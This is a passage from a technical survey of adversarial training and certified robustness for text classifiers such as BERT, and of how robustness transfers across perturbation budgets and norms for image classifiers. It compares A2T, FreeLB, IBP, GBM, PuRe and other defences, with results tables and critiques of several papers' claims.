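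Two other methods, tested for comparison, add altered text to the training data without running an attack. Back-translation translates a text into German and back into English. SSMBA hides some words and uses a language model to fill them in. Both gave some protection on the long reviews in IMDB. The A2T attack succeeded on 33.1% of reviews after back-translation and 29.5% after SSMBA, compared with 42.9% after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training with A2T. On MR, SSMBA left the attack's success rate against BERT unchanged and raised it against RoBERTa from 18.6% to 21.8%.

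SSMBA did slightly better than A2T training against the A2T-MLM attack on IMDB (59.6% versus 61.7%), perhaps because SSMBA, like the attack, takes its words from a masked language model. Yoo and Qi didn't report how the augmented networks performed against TextFooler or the other published attacks.

### Clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers, but A2T mostly raised it slightly for text classifiers. The table shows BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts from the training dataset and from a related one. MultiNLI has the same task as SNLI but more varied text.

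| Trained on, tested on | Ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM | Back-translation | SSMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, IMDB | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% | 93.97% | 93.94% |
| IMDB, Yelp | 92.13% | 92.50% | 90.67% | 91.73% | 91.59% |
| MR, MR | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% | 85.65% | 85.33% |
| MR, Yelp | 90.60% | 88.45% | 85.32% | 89.46% | 89.49% |
| Yelp, Yelp | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% | 96.46% | 96.28% |
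| Yelp, IMDB | 88.31% | 89.24% | 85.01% | 88.77% | 88.54% |
| SNLI, SNLI | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% | 90.57% | 90.23% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI | 73.34% | 73.79% | 70.93% | 72.82% | 73.27% |

The 0.52-point gain on IMDB equals 130 of the 25,000 test reviews. The 0.21-point gain on MR is about two sentences, too few to be meaningful. RoBERTa shows the same pattern, with small gains on the three review datasets and a small loss on SNLI. Across the two networks, accuracy on the related dataset improved in six of eight cases. The clearest exception was BERT trained on MR, whose accuracy on Yelp fell by more than two points.

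Substituting synonyms could act as mild augmentation, training the network to ignore small changes of wording. That fits the fact that the substitutions don't lower accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain the gain on IMDB, where back-translation and SSMBA added a similar number of texts and left accuracy unchanged. Training on texts that are hard for the network to classify may help more than training on arbitrary paraphrases.

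Keeping all the clean texts in training surely limits the loss of accuracy. It can't be the whole explanation, because A2T-MLM also kept them and still lost accuracy on every dataset.

The small share of attacked texts is another possible explanation. When Yoo and Qi varied that share from 0% to 100% for BERT on IMDB, robustness was highest at 20%, so adding more examples does not always help. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) likewise reports that test accuracy rises until adversarial texts make up roughly 30% of the training data, then declines.

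Clean accuracy can fall even when only a small share of the training texts are adversarial. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, with 10% adversarial texts. Clean accuracy, measured after each stage, was 2.3, 0.3 and 2.2 points lower than without those texts. They describe a significant gain in accuracy under attack, but in their hate speech results, accuracy under the A2T attack fell from 54.3% to 50.3%.

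A large share of adversarial examples does not necessarily reduce clean accuracy. In Ivgi and Berant's renewed schedule, half of every batch is adversarial, yet with best-first search clean accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.2% on IMDB and from 84.5% to 86.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. On SST-2 it fell from 91.9% to 91.7%.

Ivgi and Berant took unusual care in that experiment to keep the labels correct. They rejected substitutions that changed the part of speech, made the text much less fluent or shifted its meaning, and they had 25 graduate students classify the results. The students' accuracy was 96.0% on adversarial IMDB reviews, against 98.0% on the originals. On BoolQ their accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.5% and the network still improved, so the labels don't have to be perfect.

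Wrong labels could also explain why accuracy fell under A2T-MLM. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of the masked language model's substitutions change the correct answer. BERT's accuracy fell most, by 2.4 points, on SNLI, where changing one noun can turn entailment into contradiction. It fell by 1.6 points on the single sentences of MR, and by 0.9 on IMDB and 0.5 on Yelp, where reviewers usually state their verdict more than once. Yoo and Qi didn't have people check the labels, so this explanation remains an inference, but it would account for the difference between A2T and A2T-MLM, which use the same training loss, schedule and proportion of attacked texts.

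### Newer models

Nearly all these figures describe small, old networks, since BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019. Better initial training hasn't removed the weakness. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) report that DeBERTa-v3, a more recent network of the same family, correctly classifies 95.22% of clean SST-2 sentences but only 8.57% under TextFooler, compared with 91.54% and 6.59% for BERT. Wang and Lin didn't test training on substituted texts.

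*Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained a ModernBERT detector of AI-written text on pairs of original and altered passages. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught only 53.3% of AI-written texts under a mixture of word-level attacks. Under synonym replacement alone, it scored an AI-written text as more likely to be AI-written than a human text 96.2% of the time. The benefit of the training is unknown without the same figures for an ordinarily trained ModernBERT.

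Generating new adversarial examples during training also works for much larger models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes adversarial training of classifiers with up to 11.6 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as BERT. Each round adds 200 examples optimised against the current network to a growing pool, then trains on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved, as it did for BERT with A2T. These results concern the training schedule, not synonym substitution in particular.

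## Training against embedding changes and whole synonym sets

Even A2T, a word-substitution attack built for speed, has to run the classifier many times on each training text to search for substitutions. One way to avoid this search is to change the word embeddings directly with gradient steps, much as PGD changes pixels. Another is to compute bounds on the classifier's output that hold for every combination of synonyms.

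### Gradient steps on word embeddings

A network's raw input for a word is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. Small changes to such a list have no meaning. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore changed the embeddings that the network looks up for the words. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings in a text, the change is

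$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

Miyato and colleagues shift the word embeddings by one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. FGSM moves every value by the same amount, but this step moves each value in proportion to its gradient, so most of the change goes to the words that affect the loss most. Training then minimises the loss on the shifted embeddings along with the ordinary loss. Because the embeddings are also learned, the network could make a step of fixed length harmless by growing all of them very long. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

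They also used a variant, virtual adversarial training, which looks for the step that changes the network's output most. It needs no correct label, so the network can also learn from unlabelled texts.

Miyato and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary text, and they reported record results on several benchmarks and less overfitting. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) re-ran adversarial training and virtual adversarial training and got clean test errors of 6.12% and 5.69%, compared with 7.24% for an earlier network that also learned from unlabelled text.

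The altered embeddings almost never match a real word, because words are isolated points in the embedding space. BERT, for example, has only about 30,000 word pieces in a space of 768 dimensions. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* restricted the steps to directions towards existing words. Clean error was 6.08%, almost the same as without the restriction, so the gain in clean accuracy doesn't seem to depend on imitating real substitutions.

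### FreeLB

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to several steps and to large pretrained models. Like the "free" method for images, it gets a weight gradient from the backward pass of every attack step. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Add a small random change $\delta$ to the embeddings.
2. Run the network forward and backward to get the gradients with respect to the weights and to $\delta$.
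3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance along its own gradient. If the total change is now longer than $\epsilon$, scale it back to that length.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ steps, then update the weights once with the total.

The weight update is therefore an average over $K$ altered versions of each text. With $K=3$, these are the random start and the positions after one and two steps. The "free" method updates the weights at every step, so each change to the input is based on weights that have since changed. FreeLB avoids this by updating the weights only after the last step.

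Dropout causes a similar problem, because it would switch off different signals in each pass, and each pass would then use a slightly different network. FreeLB therefore switches off the same signals in all $K$ passes. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, RoBERTa's median accuracy over five runs was 85.61% with ordinary training, 87.14% with FreeLB without reusing the dropout pattern, and 88.13% with FreeLB when it reused the pattern.

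On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues say they were not trying to improve security. They measured robustness only in the embedding space, by searching near each text for the largest rise in loss. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the median rise was 0.00014 with FreeLB, 0.00061 with ordinary training and 0.0128 with PGD.

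They argue that an attacker who can change embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who can only swap words, but this is true only if the replacement word's embedding lies within the allowed distance, and often it won't. One of their tests limited the total change to 1% of the length of the whole text's embedding. For a text of 100 words with equally long embeddings, that is a tenth of the length of one word's embedding. A synonym with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original word is about 0.45 of a word embedding's length away, more than four times the limit. Training with such small changes smooths the network's response around each text, which can help on new texts, but it may never cover even one substitution.

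### The convex hull of a synonym set

Another approach chooses the allowed region to fit the synonyms. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For a word with synonyms $s_1,\dots,s_m$ (including the word itself) and embeddings $v(s_j)$, it consists of all the weighted averages

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,v(s_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j = 1$$

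Putting all the weight on one synonym gives a real substitution, and any other weighting gives a blend. An attacker can gradually adjust the weights for all words at once instead of trying combinations of synonyms one by one.

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), from 2020, blends the embeddings of a word and its synonyms using random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It trains the network on these blends and, at test time, combines the network's predictions on several of them. ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), proposed by Dong and colleagues in 2021, uses gradient steps to find the weights that raise the loss most. Because most blends don't correspond to actual words, ASCC adds a penalty that pushes the weights towards a single synonym.

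Both methods train on selected points in the hull and, like PGD on images, can miss a more damaging point. Training with them therefore does not prove that a text is safe from attack.

### Passing an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives such proofs. It replaces each number in the network with a range guaranteed to contain every value the number could take. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) adapted IBP from images to text.

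Suppose a review consists of the word "good", which the attacker may replace with "fine" or "great". Each word has an embedding of two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$. The network computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and calls the review positive if the score $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is above zero.

| Word | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
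| fine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| great | 1.2 | -0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Range from IBP | 0.6 to 1.2 | -0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 1.4 | -0.4 to 2.0 |

IBP starts with the lowest and highest value of each embedding coordinate, which form a box around the three words. For a linear layer with weights $a$ and constant $b$, and inputs between $\ell$ and $u$, the output range has

$$\text{midpoint} = a\cdot\frac{\ell+u}{2} + b, \qquad \text{half-width} = |a|\cdot\frac{u-\ell}{2}$$

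The midpoints of the two input ranges are 0.9 and 0.1, and both half-widths are 0.3. For $h_2$, the weights are 1 and -1, so the midpoint is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ and the half-width is $0.3+0.3=0.6$. This gives a range of 0.2 to 1.4. A ReLU layer would leave this range unchanged, since it contains no negative values.

All three words give a positive score, so the network is robust on this review. But the range IBP computes extends below zero, so IBP can't certify the review. IBP can fail to certify a robust text in this way, though it never certifies a text whose classification a listed substitution could change.

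### Why the bounds loosen with depth

IBP loses accuracy in two places in this example. First, the box contains points outside the convex hull of the three word vectors, such as $(0.6, -0.2)$. Second, IBP treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent at the second layer, so it adds their highest values, 1.6 and 1.4, although the first requires $x_2 = 0.4$ and the second requires $x_2 = -0.2$. The score equals $2x_1 - 1$, which runs from 0.2 to 1.4 over the box, half the width of the IBP interval.

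Every further layer can add an error of this kind. If the network repeated the same sum and difference without ReLUs, the IBP range would be 64 times too wide after 12 layers and 4,096 times too wide after 24. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. SAFER, for example, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and derives a guarantee from how consistently they receive the same label. This can greatly reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 96% to 82% in the same paper's tests as SAFER's settings favoured robustness. The paper's own method, which applies smoothing to the network's internal representation, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

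### Training for tight bounds

A network needs special training for IBP to be useful. Jia and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\,L_{\text{upper}}(\theta,x,y)$$

where $L_{\text{upper}}$ is the highest loss consistent with the final ranges, and $\kappa$ is its weight (0.8 for IMDB). An attack finds one bad input, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst case. $L_{\text{upper}}$ is an upper bound, so pushing it down limits the loss for every allowed combination. That matters for long texts: the median IMDB review had $10^{31}$ versions under their rules.

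The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under the genetic attack and certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two. Augmentation means adding four random versions of each training text.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Augmentation | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
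| IMDB, convolutional | IBP | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Augmentation | – | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | IBP | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

On IMDB, IBP training lowered clean accuracy by eight points and left a gap of only 0.8 points between the two bounds. Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from underfitting. The network scored only 86% on clean training reviews, below the ordinary network's score on test reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help.

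Each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training, but certifying 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds. The genetic attack took over 3 hours on the same reviews.

Jia and colleagues raised certified accuracy with two changes to training. First, the network learns to transform the word vectors so that synonyms form compact groups, and computes the boxes from the transformed vectors. Without this step, certified accuracy on held-out reviews never exceeded 52.2%. Second, training starts with very small boxes and gradually enlarges them. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 62.5% to 43.7% for an LSTM.

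Giving all synonyms the same vector would provide a simpler guarantee, but it would also merge words with different meanings, because a word's synonyms have synonyms of their own. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of 50,000 words would end up in a single group, including both "good" and "bad".

### A limit on the number of substitutions

The box method lets an attacker replace every word at once. Huang and colleagues wanted to certify texts against at most three substitutions, for which the box is far too large. If $x$ is the text's embedding and $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the changes from three substitutions in different places, then

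$$x + d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[(x+3d_1)+(x+3d_2)+(x+3d_3)\bigr]$$

In embedding space, a text with three substitutions is the average of three points, each made by applying one of the substitutions to the original text and tripling the resulting embedding change. The convex hull of the original text and all such tripled single substitutions therefore contains every combination of up to three substitutions. This hull has few enough corners to pass each one through the first layer, and ordinary interval bound propagation handles the remaining layers.

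Because the texts were short and the substitutions few, it was also possible to try every combination and compute the exact robust accuracy instead of a bound. These are the results on SST, a set of film-review sentences, for up to three changes. The HotFlip attack uses gradients to choose replacements, and the character changes are typing errors involving neighbouring keys.

| Changes | Training | Clean | HotFlip | Every combination |
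|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Synonyms | On HotFlip examples | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Synonyms | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Characters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Characters | On HotFlip examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Characters | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

For typing errors, the adversarially trained model was almost as accurate under the HotFlip attack as on clean text, but an exhaustive search found errors on most of the sentences that had survived HotFlip. For synonyms, the attack and the exhaustive search gave similar results, probably because the attack had far fewer versions of each sentence to miss. A sentence had at most 5,136 versions with synonyms but up to 1.4 million with typing errors. Compared with adversarial training on synonyms, IBP had 1.9 points higher true robustness and 3.3 points lower clean accuracy.

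### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the listed synonyms. In Jia and colleagues' tests, each word had at most eight replacements, chosen by distance in an embedding space and filtered by a language model. A word outside the list, an inserted or deleted word, a typing error or a paraphrase could still change the classifier's prediction on a certified review. For SNLI, the certificate covers changes to the hypothesis but not to the premise.

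Training for certificates can also encourage a network to rely on words without listed synonyms, because those words can't change. Jia and colleagues saw this risk with words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of their synonym source, and deleted all such words from the reviews. They kept the many words within the vocabulary that also have no listed synonyms.

A certificate also does not show that the listed words are true synonyms. One of their altered reviews replaces "bad" with "wicked", and another replaces "worst" with "toughest". If a listed replacement changes the correct label, the certificate guarantees that the network will misclassify the altered text.

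### Bounding slopes and curvature

The Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), which Bouri and Saoud (2025) introduced in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limits how steeply a network's outputs can change. Entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the slope of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, wherever in the input region one measures it. A change $\delta$ to the input can then move output $i$ by at most

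$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

For the linear classifier from the FGSM example, with weights $(2,-3,1)$, the entries are 2, 3 and 1. Changing each input by 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.6, the same change FGSM achieved. Training adds the sum of the entries to the loss as a penalty.

Bouri and Saoud derived the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer recurrent design with a linear core. The table shows some of their results on IMDB. A BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

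| Training | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, PWWS | BiLSTM, clean | BiLSTM, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 89.1% | 0.2% |
| IBP | 81.7% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 67.5% |
| ASCC | 84.8% | 74.0% | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 76.8% |

GBM was at least as robust as IBP and ASCC here, without their loss of clean accuracy. An epoch of BiLSTM training took 25 seconds with GBM, compared with almost five minutes with IBP. S4 remained weaker, with 49.4% accuracy under PWWS after GBM training.

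Bouri and Saoud's best IMDB result, 84.3%, is accuracy under the PSO attack in their results table. They call it certified robust accuracy, but it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The matrix doesn't prove robustness either. For the BiLSTM, it covers only the last step of reading in each direction, so it doesn't limit how the effect of a substitution early in a review builds up over the following words. For the convolutional network, it doesn't cover the layer that chooses the label.

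Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, which limits curvature, the rate at which the slopes themselves change. They derived it for LSTMs and for convolutional networks with the smooth tanh function, because the curvature of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere. Their bound on the output is

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \tfrac12\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

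where $T_{ijk}$ limits the second derivatives. They call this a tighter guarantee, but the first sum is already a valid bound by itself, so adding a second one can only loosen it. A tighter bound would replace $M_{ij}$ with the actual slope at the original text. Penalising curvature could still help as a training method.

The reported gains over GBM reach 23.4 points, but the two methods were tested on different kinds of samples. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that their network had classified correctly, while the GBM results, copied from the 2025 paper, come from randomly chosen test texts. Multiplying Bouri and colleagues' figures by clean accuracy makes the two sets of results roughly comparable. Yahoo! Answers is a set of questions on ten topics.

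| Dataset and network | GBM, clean | GBM, under PSO | Tensor, clean | Tensor, under PSO as reported | Tensor, as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo!, convolutional | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo!, BiLSTM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

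On that basis, the tensor made all four networks less robust than they were with GBM alone, and the same is true under the other two attacks. The paper also calls its reported 90.7% certified, but this figure is again accuracy under PSO.

### Defences under the same attack

Results from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on which synonyms the attacker may use and how many words may change. *Searching for an Effective Defender*, the 2021 benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, fixes the synonym sets, the share of words an attack may change and how many times the attack may run the classifier. It also introduces FreeLB++, which takes more steps than FreeLB and removes the limit on the total change to the embeddings.

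Bouri and Saoud list results for BERT on IMDB that appear to come from this benchmark, since their figures for ordinary training and mixup match the benchmark's.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | 93.5% | 9.5% |

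FreeLB++ trains against embedding changes and uses no synonym list, yet it was the most robust of these defences and slightly improved clean accuracy. Its advantage over FreeLB fits the calculation above, in which a tight limit on the embedding change excluded even close synonyms. ASCC and SAFER both depend on a synonym list, and neither did well against an attack that can use words outside the list. SAFER was no more robust than ordinary training.

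In the same list, GBM has 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, only 1.5 points below its clean accuracy. This was measured in a separate test on 500 reviews with TextFooler's original settings, so it isn't directly comparable. As with mixup, the training could hinder TextFooler's search without removing the adversarial texts, because a penalty on slopes makes the network's probabilities change less. Rescaling the network's scores before the attack would help distinguish this from real robustness.

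### Removing a principal component

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence in 2025, called PuRe, that uses neither adversarial examples nor synonym lists. It changes the last layer of a pretrained language model, where every word piece in the text has its own vector. If $X$ is the table of these vectors and $v_1$ is the direction along which they are largest overall (the top principal component), PuRe replaces $X$ with

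$$X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

For a text with two vectors, $(6,1)$ and $(3,-2)$, the dominant direction is the first coordinate, and removing it leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-2)$. The model then combines the resulting vectors into one for the whole text and trains as usual. Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, so spreading information more evenly leaves fewer weak points.

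These results are for BERT, attacked on the whole SST-2 test set. The competing defences use the same setup as in the 2021 benchmark, but the attacks use TextAttack's default settings, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.09% | 6.32% | 13.78% |
| PGD on embeddings | 91.21% | 12.63% | 22.30% |
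| FreeLB | 92.15% | 10.76% | 20.92% |
| DNE | 86.72% | 10.94% | 19.67% |
| PuRe | 90.88% | 30.37% | 36.02% |

PuRe lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy and was far more robust than the other methods. It also beat training on a fixed set of adversarial texts, even when that set included four altered versions of every training sentence. But on MRPC, a paraphrase detection task, DNE was more accurate than PuRe under TextFooler (21.97% versus 17.22%), though its clean accuracy was nine points lower.

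The benefit was much smaller for Qwen2.5, a more recent model built to generate text. Removing one component raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.66% to 9.06% and left its accuracy under PWWS unchanged at 16.91%. Removing three raised these figures to 13.18% and 21.86% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.47% to 91.16%. Wang and colleagues think such models have several dominant directions. These tests used only general-purpose attacks, and an attack designed for PuRe could lower accuracy further.

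## Whether robustness extends to attacks not used in training

A robust accuracy figure describes one set of allowed changes and one way of searching it. Papers and readers often stretch it into three broader claims:

- **A stronger search within the same limits.** A network trained against seven-step PGD at 8/255 will also resist a longer or cleverer attack at 8/255.
- **Larger limits.** The same network will resist changes of 12/255.
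- **Another kind of change.** The network will also resist rotated images, or a text classifier trained on synonyms will also resist misspellings.

The min-max objective supports only the claim about stronger searches, because changes outside the allowed set $\Delta$ never enter the formula.

Even within the set of changes allowed in training, robustness depends on how well the training attack covered that set. Image classifiers trained with PGD have held up well against stronger attacks, but a sentence classifier trained on typing errors lost most of its apparent robustness when researchers tried every allowed combination of errors.

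### Budgets beyond the training value

Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained networks at perturbation budgets other than the one used in training. Accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as high as at the training budget. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just past the training budget of 0.3.

The brightness thresholds in the network's first layer probably explain the drop. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that the layer's main filters had learned thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. An attacker can therefore raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, the training budget, without affecting these filters. Raising the pixel to 0.35 activates some of them, and the attacker can do this across the whole background at once.

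Such a simple defence doesn't work on photographs, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 declines more gradually. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 at each of five budgets and tested every network at all five with 20-step PGD.

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
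| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Against attacks at 8/255, twice its training budget, the network trained at 4/255 keeps most of the robustness of the network trained at 8/255, and its clean accuracy is 4.4 points higher. However, PGD overstates the robustness of the networks trained at small budgets. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy falls to 7.12% for the network trained at 1/255 and to 26.78% for the one trained at 4/255, compared with 31.29% for the one trained at 8/255.

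Hou and Liu ran a similar test on text. They trained BERT on AG News against TextFooler, varying how far a replacement's embedding could be from the original word's. Training with a limit of 0.3 gave 45.9% accuracy against attacks at that limit but only 8.2% at 0.9, about the same as ordinary training (7.9%). Training at 0.9 gave 23.3% at 0.9 and 50.2% at 0.3, so the looser limit was better even against the milder attack. Training at 0.9 lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Some of the remaining failures at 0.9 may be invalid examples.

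### One network for a range of budgets

A developer who wants the best accuracy at every budget could train a separate network for each. Hou and Liu propose a single one, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), which receives the budget as a second input. A small added module turns the budget into a scale $\Gamma(\epsilon)$ and a shift $B(\epsilon)$ for each channel of an internal signal $h$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; (1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\,h + B(\epsilon)$$

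All other weights are the same at every budget, and the additions enlarge a ResNet-18 by only 4.6%.

Training draws the budget at random, with extra weight on clean images. With $N$ non-zero budgets, the probability of drawing zero is

$$p = \frac{M}{M+N}$$

and the non-zero budgets share the rest equally. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $M$ was 3 and the non-zero budgets were 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Training therefore used a clean image three times in seven and each non-zero budget one time in seven. PGD then attacked the image within the chosen budget, and the network received that budget along with the altered image.

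The table compares TCN with the network trained at the matching budget.

| Test budget | PGD, matching network | PGD, TCN | AutoAttack, matching network | AutoAttack, TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 95.09% | 93.85% | 95.09% | 93.85% |
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 87.46% | 83.65% | 84.25% |
| 2/255 | 79.28% | 80.49% | 75.03% | 73.92% |
| 4/255 | 65.51% | 66.36% | 56.07% | 54.66% |
| 8/255 | 43.10% | 45.16% | 31.29% | 25.28% |

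Hou and Liu write that TCN matches or beats the best ordinary PGD-trained network at every budget under every attack. In their own AutoAttack results, however, TCN does worse from 2/255 upwards. With a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, TCN is 1.5 points ahead under PGD but 13 points behind under AutoAttack (24.47% against 37.51%), so its lead under PGD probably comes from PGD failing to find changes that would fool it. The comparison networks are also weak. In *Robust Alignment*, a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training reached 46.74% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

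A larger problem is that these results assume the network is given the attacker's budget. When it is set for clean images but the images are attacked with PGD at 8/255, its accuracy is 11.68%. Always setting it for 8/255 avoids this but lowers clean accuracy to 87.44%. This fixed setting is still useful, because a plain network trained on random budgets had about the same clean accuracy (87.59%) but only 39.21% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Hou and Liu leave the case of an unknown budget to future work.

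TCN was also tested at perturbation budgets not used in training. At 7/255, it reached 51.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.70% for the network trained at 8/255. But 7/255 lies between two training budgets, so this result doesn't test the claim about larger budgets.

### From one norm to another

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with PGD under an $\ell_2$ limit, a constraint not used in training. Accuracy stayed good even for changes of length 4.5, which are large enough to confuse a person. Later tests showed that the network was much less robust to $\ell_2$ changes than this result suggested.

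Tramèr and Boneh trained the same design in a similar way and allowed $\ell_2$ changes of length 2. Accuracy was 78.1% under PGD, but 14.0% under an attack that uses only the network's answers, not its gradients. 11.3% of images survived all three of their $\ell_2$ attacks, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network.

The thresholds in the first layer are again responsible. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, an attacker can raise 25 black pixels from 0 to 0.4, which is enough to activate some of the filters. But these filters have zero slope at a black pixel, so PGD gets no gradient through them.

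On CIFAR-10, the transfer to $\ell_2$ is more genuine. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested a ResNet-18 trained at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 48.1% against attacks within that budget and 59.8% against $\ell_2$ changes of length up to 0.5. Against $\ell_1$ changes, which are limited by the sum of their absolute values, its accuracy was 7.7% at a budget of 12.

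An $\ell_1$ budget of 12 allows much less total change than an attack that moves all 3,072 colour values by 8/255, which adds up to about 96. But an $\ell_1$ attacker can concentrate the change, for example by moving 24 values by half their range, and training at 8/255 never changed any value by nearly that much. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows only one value to move that far.

Robustness transfers better in the other direction. Tramèr and Boneh trained wide CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, an $\ell_1$ budget of about 7.8, or both. The last column is union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack tested.

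| Trained on | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ changes | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ changes | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
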